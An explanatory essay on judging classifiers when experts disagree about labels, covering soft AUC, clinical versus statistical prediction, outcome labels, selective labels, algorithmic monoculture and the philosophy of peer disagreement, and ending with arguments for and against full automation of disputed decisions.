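Developers can compare a classifier with experts more fairly by removing one expert from the panel, then scoring that expert and the classifier against those who remain. Both then have the same answer key, which excludes the removed expert's vote. This is often difficult because it requires data on each expert's separate answers. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered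 the photographs usable in 318 cases, but the researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's separate list of diagnoses in only 78 of those. The dermatologists had been less confident about these 78 than about the other 240, so the results may not apply to ordinary cases.

An easier change is to stop calling the result accuracy. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reporting percent positive agreement and percent negative agreement when experts can reasonably disagree. These are the shares of the experts' "yes" and "no" cases on which the classifier gives the same answer. The new names don't imply who is right, but the numbers are the same, and a hospital manager may well read "95% agreement" as "95% correct".

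Developers can also keep the split in the answer key and score the classifier against soft labels. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, adapted AUC for this purpose. Ordinary AUC looks at every pair made up of one positive and one negative case, and counts how often the classifier gives the positive one the higher score. In the soft version, every case is partly positive and partly negative, and each pair counts in proportion:

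soft AUC = (sum of p₁ × (1 − p₂) over all pairs) / (total positive share × total negative share)

Here p₁ is the positive share of the case that the classifier scored higher, and p₂ is that of the case it scored lower.

Suppose 100%, 60% and 0% of pathologists called three slides atypia. A classifier that ranks the slides in that order has a soft AUC of (0.4 + 1 + 0.6) / (1.6 × 1.4), or 0.89. If it puts the disputed slide last, its soft AUC is 0.63. With majority labels, the same mistake would lower the ordinary AUC from 1 to 0.5. The drop in soft AUC is about half as large, which seems right for a slide that 40% of pathologists would have called benign. Even the correct order does not score 1, because the disputed slide counts as partly positive and partly negative.

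When Lionetti and colleagues used soft scores to re-evaluate four image-recognition networks on skin photographs and chest X-rays, the ranking often changed, and an older network, VGG-16, ranked first on several tasks. The soft scores also ranked the networks more consistently when the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations. Consistency is useful to a developer choosing a model, but it does not show that the chosen model would be better for patients, and the researchers say the clinical effect still needs study. Their formulas apply directly only to yes-or-no labels and require the individual annotations, or at least the proportion giving each label, which few public medical datasets include.

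A good soft score also does not settle the decision. Gordon and colleagues point out that a platform has to leave a comment up or take it down, and 40% of people may reject whichever it chooses, however well the model predicted the split.

None of these scores can show whether the majority was right. Checking that requires a label that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions, such as a biopsy result or a later diagnosis. Many tasks have no such label, and where one exists, it can be slow and expensive to collect. One manager in the hospital study thought it would take at least a year to find out whether a negative breast result had been wrong, but the follow-up in the trials lasted only three months.

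## When later events can settle a disputed label

Some labels are predictions, such as a doctor's judgment that a lesion will turn into cancer or a judge's that a defendant will miss the next court date. Later events can show whether the prediction was right, and an outcome label records what happened, regardless of how many experts expected something else. Two pathologists who disagree about whether a slide shows atypia may both be applying defensible standards, but if they disagree about whether the patient will have breast cancer within ten years, one of them is wrong.

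Predictions given as probabilities take longer to check. If one woman stays healthy, that is consistent with both a 20% and a 40% forecast of cancer, but the number of cancers among a thousand similar women will fit one forecast much better than the other.

The case for automation is strongest when later events can show which expert was right. If experts disagree in these cases, a person's treatment depends on who happened to be on duty, and researchers can measure whether a fixed rule would have been right more often. Psychologists have been making that comparison since the 1940s.

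### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, an expert forms a judgement from the information about a person, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the information and always gives the same answer for the same input. In one study Meehl reviewed, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted students' first-year grades using interviews, questionnaires and test results. They did no better than a formula that used only each student's high-school rank and an aptitude score. Meehl found about twenty such comparisons, including some on parole and recovery from mental illness, and in all but one the formula was at least roughly as accurate as the experts.

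*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, so in many studies the two were about equally good. A formula that is only as accurate as an expert is still attractive, because it costs almost nothing to run and treats identical cases identically.

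Meehl himself described an exception. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Experts can notice rare facts that no formula includes, but they also have to recognise which of them justify overruling the formula. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse against the formulas when the information included a clinical interview, even though one would expect such facts to come up in an interview.

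### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A formula fitted only to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who judged from personality test scores how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, a standard distinction at the time. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from each patient's 11 test scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated with those diagnoses at 0.28, and the equations' ratings at 0.31.

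The equation gives each test score the weight that the psychologist usually gives it, but leaves out the psychologist's variation from one patient to the next. If that variation is random, it cannot help the prediction, and it weakens the connection between the ratings and the truth:

correlation of ratings with truth = correlation of habit with truth × √(share of variation in ratings that comes from habit)

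A psychologist's correlation would fall from 0.31 to 0.28 if the habit accounted for (0.28 / 0.31)², or about 82%, of the variation in the ratings and the other 18% were random. But some of what the equation leaves out is probably useful knowledge, which would offset part of the lost accuracy, so the random part may well be larger than 18%.

Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction right, so that a higher test score still counted in a student's favour. He also tried giving every standardised piece of information the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the recorded result:

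| What was predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the average judge in every row. They work because the pieces of information tend to agree, so different weightings produce similar rankings. Fitted weights did worse than equal weights in two of the three rows, probably because the samples were too small to estimate good weights. Dawes concluded that people are useful mainly for choosing what to look at and knowing which direction is good, while a formula should combine the information.

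Two of these results support the argument less strongly than they appear to, because their labels are expert opinions. Clinicians made the psychiatric diagnoses and professors gave the Oregon ratings, although these were not the judges being tested. Only the grades are close to an outcome label, although professors assigned them too.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein put the consistency argument in general terms in *Noise*. For predictions of a quantity, they split the average squared error into two parts:

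average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average. Suppose 20% of women with a certain kind of lesion will develop cancer. Pathologists' estimates of this risk average 23%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Averaging the estimates of four pathologists who err independently divides the squared noise by four, so the error falls to 9 + 4 = 13. A rule that always gave the pathologists' average, 23%, would have an error of 9. It would use no information beyond the pathologists' estimates, and it would keep their bias of 3 percentage points.

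Consistency therefore removes only the noise. If the average estimate were 35% instead of 23%, the bias would contribute 225 to the squared error and the noise only 16, so a perfectly consistent rule would have almost as much error as the pathologists. The formula also gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same size. That is reasonable for a prediction, but a doctor deciding whom to treat may have good reason to fear a missed cancer more than a false alarm.

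The book cites more recent evidence, in which researchers compared psychologists' assessments of candidates for executive jobs with the candidates' later performance. The researchers also built 10,000 formulas with random weights and tried them on three groups of candidates. In one group, 77% of the formulas predicted performance better than the psychologists did, and in the other two groups all of them did.

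### Learning from patients' reports of pain

A model trained on outcomes can also correct a bias that experts share, because it doesn't have to copy their judgments. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tried this with knee X-rays in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage that the scale ignores.

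Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported, and tested it on patients it had not seen. Had they trained it on the radiologists' grades, as is usual, it would have learned to ignore the same damage. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%, so the images contained information about these patients' pain that the grades did not capture. The network explained less of the gap when the training group lacked racial and social diversity.

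Reported pain is subjective, but it still works as an outcome label here because it comes from the patient, not from the radiologist whose grade is in question, and because pain is one of the main things doctors are trying to relieve. The network explained only about 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. It also didn't show which features of the knee mattered, so a surgeon couldn't add them to the old scale. But a network trained on the majority vote of radiologists, even a very large panel of them, could not have found what they all overlooked.

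### Forecasters and diagnosticians in 2026

The formulas in Meehl's review used a few numbers that a person had to choose. Current AI systems can process news reports or a patient's history directly, so they are an alternative to experts for much more of the work.

Forecasting contests are a clean test because the event settles the question, and people learn the answer whatever the forecast was. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the same questions to professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The organisation behind ForecastBench, another test, also concluded in 2026 that AI systems had probably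 reached parity with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, which shows a limit of averaging. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but adding many poor forecasters to a good team can add more error than it cancels.

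In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system starts with a short summary of a case, then requests more history, examinations or tests, and a second program reveals each finding only on request. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinicians working together and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

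The test cases have known answers. They include 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published, and a second group closer to what an emergency department usually sees. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
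| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

The system scored 80% on the emergency cases, while physicians scored 47%. A version designed to spend less on tests still got 81% of the complex cases right.

These gaps are far larger than the 10% advantage Grove and colleagues found for formulas, and copying an answer key based on the same doctors' opinions cannot explain them. But the doctors worked alone, mostly on cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist, and the researchers did not test specialist teams. The simulation also supplied findings in words, whereas a doctor must first notice a rash or hear a heart murmur. A correct diagnosis is only part of what a patient needs, so the scores don't measure whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians in a study at a Boston hospital.

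### When the decision hides the outcome

In these contests, everyone's answer gets checked, but elsewhere the expert's decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) call this the selective labels problem in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. For example, a test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, and a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released them.

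The missing outcomes can bias a model's predictions. Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical in the court's records. The judge jails half of them because their behavior in the courtroom is worrying, and releases the other half. Of the 500 released, 10% miss their court date. A model trained only on the outcomes of the released defendants would predict a 10% risk for the whole group. But if 40% of the jailed defendants would have missed their date, releasing everyone would produce a rate of 25%.

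Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with much of this difficulty in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. They trained a model on the records of released defendants and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. Missed court appearances would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

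The simulation relied on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers also ran a check that didn't need them. Judges in the city saw broadly similar defendants, but some judges released many more than others did. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and let the model jail the riskiest until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would have. Everyone the model left free had actually been released, so their outcomes were known. The model again did better than the stricter judges.

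This check works only for making a lenient judge stricter. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes for those defendants, and collecting more records from the same courts will not help. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes usually assume that each kind of case had at least some chance of being observed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when experts consistently make the decision that hides the outcome.

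If a pathologist sees atypia in a biopsy and a surgeon removes the lesion, nobody will find out whether it would have become cancer. The patient may stay healthy because the diagnosis was wrong, or because it was right and the operation worked.

### When the recorded outcome is only part of the aim

Even when no outcomes are missing, a model may be predicting the wrong thing. De-Arteaga and colleagues criticise research on the superiority of formulas because it often assumes that the recorded outcome is exactly what the decision is meant to achieve. Their example is a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide whether a report needs an investigation and a home visit. A risk model used to support them predicts whether the child will later be removed from the family, because agencies record removals.

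Removal indicates serious risk, but a child can also be at risk in a family that needs help rather than separation. A worker who sends someone to visit such a family may be right even if no removal follows, and the visit may be what prevents it. A model trained on removals would count the visit as a false alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that if workers adapted to the model, the agency could end up investigating mainly the families it was going to separate, and other families might come to see it as an adversary.

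The gap between a recorded outcome and what a decision-maker needs to know can be large even when the outcome seems sensible. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Costs are objective and don't need a panel to settle them, but the clinics needed to know who was ill. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

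Bail decisions have this weakness too. New York law required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A judge who also worried about a threatened witness could seem bad at predicting missed appearances, because the study's main outcome did not measure that concern. Predictions of reoffending usually rely on new arrests, which depend partly on where police look for crime.

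### Combining experts' consistency with outcomes

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to use both sources of information, learning from experts where they are consistent and from outcomes elsewhere. The difficulty is that an organisation's records usually contain one expert's decision per case, so nobody can count how many others would have agreed. Their method estimates it indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict what the expert decided, using all the past cases.
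2. Find the cases where the model is nearly certain of the decision, for example at least 95% sure that a worker would order an investigation. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, workers really did order one in about 95% of such cases.
3. Check that this certainty does not come from one or two people. Someone who always works nights may see a special kind of call and always treat it the same way, which would look like agreement among experts.
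4. For the cases that pass, train the final model on the experts' decision. For all the others, train it on the recorded outcome.

In the third step, they calculate for each expert how much the prediction would change if that expert's past cases counted slightly more. They then rank the experts by influence and calculate the average rank, weighted by influence. With four experts, the result is 1 if one expert has all the influence and 2.5 if all four have equal influence. A low result suggests that the apparent consensus is one person's habit.

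The method can identify consistency but not disagreement. If the step 1 model's prediction of a worker's decision is uncertain, the workers may be divided, or the model may be poor at predicting them. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about those cases and use the outcome as the label.

Combining expert judgments with observed outcomes makes sense because each tends to be available where the other is weak. When judges disagree about a type of defendant, some of these defendants go free and their outcomes become known. When all judges would jail such a defendant, there is no outcome to observe, so a model can learn only from the judges' shared opinion. In the hotline's data, the researchers found families that workers treated as high-risk but that a model of removals did not rate that way. Using the combined labels significantly improved precision for these cases, meaning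 that a larger share of the reports the model flagged were ones it should have flagged.

All this assumes that consistent experts are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the experts may instead share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest comparing how often the experts' consistent decisions go against different demographic groups. A difference could be a warning sign, but the comparison cannot prove either fairness or bias. If radiologists consistently gave low grades to X-rays of painful knees, for example, this method would teach the model those grades and discard the patients' reports in the cases where the reports were most informative.

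### When the image may not contain the answer

An outcome label can also be correct and relevant but still hard to predict. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to name skin conditions in magnified photographs from a public collection. All five got the same 823 images wrong. If each network's errors had been spread randomly across the images, all five would have shared between zero and three errors.

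The researchers then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists did not know the correct labels.

| | Images every network got right | Images every network got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' answers that were correct | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement with the correct label (Cohen's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
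| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Although the two kinds of kappa are not strictly comparable, the dermatologists agreed with each other noticeably more than with the true diagnoses on the difficult images, so they evidently shared some mistakes. The majority classified 18 of the 58 melanomas in this group as ordinary moles. Labels set by majority vote would have recorded those cancers as harmless, and a classifier trained to reproduce the labels would have been scored as correct when it missed them.

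The labels are probably sound. Cino and colleagues could trace the source for 254 of the difficult images, and for 245 of these a laboratory had examined the tissue. That check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the photograph, though a pathologist still had to read the slide, and pathologists disagree about some slides.

Part of the explanation is that the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise poor. Such images were more common in the difficult group. Applying a rule consistently cannot recover a detail that the camera did not record. Replacing the dermatologist with a classifier would give these patients a wrong answer sooner, whereas either the dermatologist or the classifier could request a better photograph or a biopsy.

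It is harder to tell whether the remaining images lack the answer. The networks had trained on the same collection and may have missed the same clues, as radiologists had missed signs of pain in the knee. A better model might find those clues. Adding the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position did not noticeably improve the networks' predictions, which surprised the researchers because doctors rely on those facts. Until a method does better on these images, a hospital has no evidence that automation would resolve the disagreement correctly.

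### What the check has to measure

A recorded outcome can therefore justify automation only if it is independent of the disputed opinions and measures what the decision is meant to achieve. Outcomes in forecasting contests meet both conditions. The hotline's record of removals meets the first reasonably well and the second only in part. A vote by a larger panel of pathologists may address exactly the right question, but it fails the first condition because it only adds more opinions.

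Sometimes an organisation can meet both conditions by changing the question. A hospital could train a classifier to predict which women will develop cancer, instead of training it to identify "atypia". It would have to follow patients for years and account for the operations some of them had in the meantime. If the predictions then proved more accurate than the pathologists', the pathologists' disagreement about what counts as atypia would be a poor reason to keep using their diagnoses as the label. The hospital would still have to choose how high a risk justifies surgery, because a follow-up study cannot settle that. A platform deciding whether a comment is hateful usually cannot change the question in this way, because there is no later event to predict.

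## The argument against full automation when nothing settles the label

Where no later event or independent test can show which expert is right, nobody can measure whether a classifier labels cases better than people do. Defenders of human decisions argue from this to a limit on full automation, in six steps:

1. On some cases, careful and well-informed experts still disagree.
2. For those cases, no outcome or agreed test picks out the right label.
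3. The developers of a classifier must therefore choose whose labels it will reproduce, or choose a rule for merging them.
4. That choice affects people, and the classifier applies it to every case at once.
5. Testing the classifier against the same labels cannot reveal that the choice was bad.
6. So the decision should belong to a person who can give reasons and be overruled.

Steps 1 to 5 hold up fairly well for a limited group of cases. The conclusion needs more support than they give it.

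### Finding the cases the argument is about

Careful experts can go on disagreeing. The breast pathology specialists who discussed ten slides in two long meetings still split five to four on one of them. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of misinformation in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web links they judged.

But a split vote on its own is weak evidence of a lasting dispute. The specialists disagreed about another of those ten slides until a further stain identified the cells. An organisation has to rule out slips, missing information and unclear instructions before it can say that careful, informed people disagree, and few collect the data needed to do this.

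A label that nobody has checked is also easy to mistake for one that nothing can settle. Following patients for years could settle some disputes about biopsies, but no later event can settle whether a comment is hateful. Gordon and colleagues expect much of the disagreement about harassment to last, because people contest where the line should be. The argument does not cover disputes that an adopted rule can settle, such as those about lesions that pathologists can measure against the 2 mm limit.

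### What experts should learn from disagreement

Philosophers debate what a careful person should believe after learning that someone equally capable, with the same evidence, reached the opposite conclusion. Hardly any of them argue that the person should always keep exactly the same belief, but a classifier that gives one confident label to a case on which experts disagree behaves as if that were right.

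Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which equally good judges who disagree should give each other's judgement as much weight as their own. He imagines that you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races and disagree about which horse won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time this happened, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever learning the result of a race. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should consider each of you equally likely to be right. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar position. He argues that people respond imperfectly to their evidence and that being rational includes allowing for this, so the disagreement of other competent people often requires you to be much less confident.

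Suppose one pathologist is 80% confident that a slide shows atypia and an equally good colleague is 20% confident. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view takes no account of the evidence on the slide. If the tissue supports a confidence of 20%, one pathologist read it correctly and the other misread it, yet under this view both should move equally far. The result is stranger when both are wrong. If the evidence supports 30% and the pathologists start at 70% and 90%, they should settle on 80%, and that shared mistake counts as the reasonable opinion.

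Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which the original evidence and the opinions of others both count. On this view, even a mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less sure of it if one colleague after another independently calls it unsound, because she cannot be certain that she is the one who has read it correctly. But a valid proof is still strong evidence, and a colleague's failure to recognize its validity does not cancel that evidence.

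Elga's view implies that a classifier should report something close to "50% atypia" for a slide that divides experts evenly, which is what training on soft labels tends to produce. On Kelly's view, that figure is incomplete because it records only what the experts thought, so somebody should look at the slide again, knowing that colleagues disagree about it. A classifier does process the image, but it is trained to predict the experts' labels, so it has no separate standard for what the image supports.

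Kelly also suspects that the same evidence can sometimes permit a range of opinions, so two people could differ slightly without either being unreasonable. If he is right, experts can sometimes disagree without any of them making a mistake.

The two views differ less when there are many experts. Kelly accepts that if enormous numbers of equally capable people were evenly divided, all of them should suspend judgement, whatever the original evidence supported. Elga accepts that 99 equally good judges should swamp your own opinion. A majority vote justifies a confident label only if the assumptions about the experts' accuracy and independence hold. If 100 pathologists were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a 60–40 vote for atypia would make atypia more than 20 million times as likely as benign, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand. But pathologists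 like that would split about 70–30 on average. If one kind of slide keeps producing votes of 60–40, the assumptions are false for that kind of slide and the calculation doesn't apply. Elga notes that his view has to allow for how independently people reached their conclusions.

Disputes about values are harder still. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and the place of rights in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion, however clever and honest Beth is. If Ann set all those questions aside, she would have no basis for judging Beth's ability. Under the equal weight view, she therefore doesn't have to move halfway toward Beth's position.

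Annotators who disagree about hateful speech may well be in Ann's position. A developer can still average their votes, and may have good reasons to do so for fairness, but cannot present the average as what each annotator should rationally believe.

Building either theory into software as if it were settled would be rash. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, so the view itself implies that anyone who believes it should believe it less. Both theories also concern belief, and a platform can't suspend judgement as a believer can, because it must either leave the comment up or take it down. The theories give good reason to distrust a confident label on a split case, but they don't settle who should make the decision.

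### Choosing a standard

Developers cannot avoid taking sides just by collecting more labels. If they train on one haematologist's labels, Gitau observes, the classifier learns that person's version of the professional standard. If they merge datasets from several hospitals, they combine different local conventions, usually without recording which convention each label followed. In Gitau's example, a classifier gives a borderline bone marrow cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor B-cell. The usual practice is to report only "plasma cell", and the cell then counts towards a diagnosis that can lead to chemotherapy.

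Reporting the 52% would be more honest, but full automation still requires a decision about the patient's file. Whoever sets the cut-off, whether at 50% or 70%, chooses how the disputed cases are decided.

A human pathologist also applies one version of the standard, but a widely used classifier can apply its version to far more people than one pathologist sees, and its labels can come from very few people. Högberg and colleagues mention the 40 contractors whose preferences OpenAI used to adjust a version of its language model GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers warned that this group was "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

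### What happens when everyone uses the same classifier

Suppose that 40% of qualified reviewers would accept a disputed application, and that the applicant can try five of them, who decide independently. The chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the applicant has about a 92% chance of at least one acceptance. Now suppose that all five use the same classifier, trained to follow the majority. Since 60% of reviewers would refuse, the classifier refuses every time, and the applicant's chance falls to zero even though the classifier predicts the majority's opinion perfectly.

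*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models or data. It cites the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argue that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the system is accurate overall. In their view, one employer's arbitrary refusal does not in itself wrong an applicant, who can go elsewhere, but refusal by every employer for the same reason does. They suggest making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending.

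The best reply, from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), is that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, whichever system employers use. The five-reviewer example obscures this because the number of people accepted can change. Suppose 40% of reviewers would accept each of 100 applicants, 60% would accept each of another 100, and all 200 apply to five reviewers. Independent reviewers would make about 500 offers, spread over roughly 191 people. A shared majority classifier would also make 500 offers, but with five going to each of the same 100 people. If these are jobs, each successful applicant can take only one, so the employers have to go back down the list to fill the other 400 places.

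The example therefore exaggerates the loss wherever people compete for fixed places. It applies better where accepting one person does not take a place from another, as when a patient asks a second insurer to cover a treatment or a user posts a removed comment on another platform. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people in such settings. Their example is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, though they expect competition between the juries to soften the effect. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

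The 92% also depends on the reviewers being independent. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people make correlated mistakes because they share a culture, biases and information. If the five reviewers always agreed, the applicant's chance would stay at 40%. Variety among reviewers also helps only if a single "yes" is good for the person being judged. A woman with a borderline biopsy doesn't benefit from one pathologist in five calling it benign unless that pathologist is right.

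Sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse in another way. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human reviewer or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either reviewer. The paper proves that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does best by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both make worse hires than if neither had adopted it.

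A small example shows how this can happen. Three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. In a standard model of ranking errors, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. Let the factor be 0.50 for the human reviewers and 0.46 for the algorithm, so that the reviewers put the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire:

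| | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its own reviewer** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns. But when both firms choose it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get with two separate reviewers. The firm that hires second loses a fresh opinion because it has to work from the same list, with the same mistakes.

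The difference here is tiny, and Hedden and Raghavan describe the effect as modest and limited to particular conditions. As a remedy, they suggest a shared algorithm that averages all the firms' separate estimates. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, this algorithm chose better people than separate decisions did. Building one would mean continuing to collect every firm's estimates, which might defeat the purpose of automating. Both papers also assume that some applicants really are better and that reviewers see this imperfectly, so their results don't carry over to disputes that have no right answer.

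Uniform decisions can also prevent people from discovering that hidden answer. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing between two options whose success rates they did not know. When everyone shared all the results, unlucky early results could lead the whole group to abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups that did not share results were more likely, taken together, to produce enough evidence to identify it. Differences between judges similarly made the New York bail study possible, because lenient judges had released people whom stricter judges would have jailed. If every judge had followed one rule, nobody would have known how those defendants would behave if released.

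These are reasons to avoid a single shared classifier, but not necessarily to have people decide, because a developer could train several classifiers on different experts and pick one at random for each application. If 40% of the classifiers would accept an applicant, five separate draws give the same 92% chance of at least one acceptance. Creel prefers randomisation by individual firms to a mixture of fixed algorithms.

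### Testing against the same labels

Elga's horse races also show why an ordinary accuracy test cannot justify the choice of labels. Pathologists A and B disagreed on 30 of 100 slides. If a hospital uses A's labels as ground truth, A and a classifier that copies A perfectly both score 100%, while B scores 70%. If it uses B's labels, A and the classifier score 70%. Changing the labels changes the scores but adds no information about the slides. Gitau similarly points out that a classifier's 94% accuracy on labels like these does not mean that its output matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

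The test does show whether the classifier has learned what its developers meant it to learn. Other checks can expose a bad choice of labels. These include a second panel recruited differently, complaints from the people affected, and the record of successful appeals. If a second panel disagrees with the first, the hospital learns that the 94% depends on whom it asked, though the first panel may still be right. Some of these checks work only after the classifier has been deciding real cases for a while.

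### Why a person?

Even if everything so far is true, it does not follow that a person should decide the disputed cases. If nothing can confirm the classifier's answer on such a case, nothing can confirm the person's answer either, and the same reasoning would equally support tossing a coin.

The argument against full automation has to rest on what a person can do besides choose a label. A reviewer can notice a fact that the form has no field for. A reviewer can also explain a rejection to the applicant, who can then dispute the reason, perhaps by showing that it rests on a mistake. A senior colleague who finds the reason poor can reverse the decision without waiting for developers to relabel a dataset and retrain the classifier. All of this helps people find and correct bad decisions, though it doesn't make the first decision more likely to be right.

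These advantages come from the procedure, and having a human decide doesn't guarantee them. An official who gives no reasons and can't be overruled is no better than a classifier, and may be worse. A classifier already has some of these advantages if a person will promptly reconsider its decisions on request. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its last step. When careful experts disagree and nothing settles the label, the affected person should be able to reach someone who will look at the case and give reasons, and who can change the result. Whether that has to happen before the decision takes effect depends on the circumstances.

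### The case for automating anyway

The most obvious objection is that assigning cases to people also leaves the result to chance. If pathologists would split 60–40 on a patient's slide, her diagnosis depends on who is on duty, and she doesn't know that. A classifier at least removes that source of luck, which is the consistency argument again.

One advantage of the human lottery is that a second opinion is worth having, because the second pathologist may differ from the first, whereas asking the same classifier twice is pointless. But this helps only patients who know that the diagnosis is disputable and can get another one. For everyone else, the lottery has little to recommend it unless fairness requires one. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires giving people equal chances of something indivisible when they have equal claims to it. That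 might justify a lottery between two equally deserving applicants for the last place on a course, but it is a poor reason for leaving a cancer diagnosis to chance.

A second objection appeals to the rule of law. A published rule treats like cases alike, and people can read it, plan around it and campaign to change it. This is a strong argument for rules, but a neural network trained on split votes is not a published rule. Nobody can read the network to find out why one comment stays up and a similar one comes down. It treats cases alike if they look alike in its input, but experts often disagree about whether those cases are alike in the ways that matter. If an organisation can write down a rule that the people concerned accept, it should do so, and automating that rule is then much easier to justify. It should expect some gaming, since a single known test is easier to game than several different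 ones.

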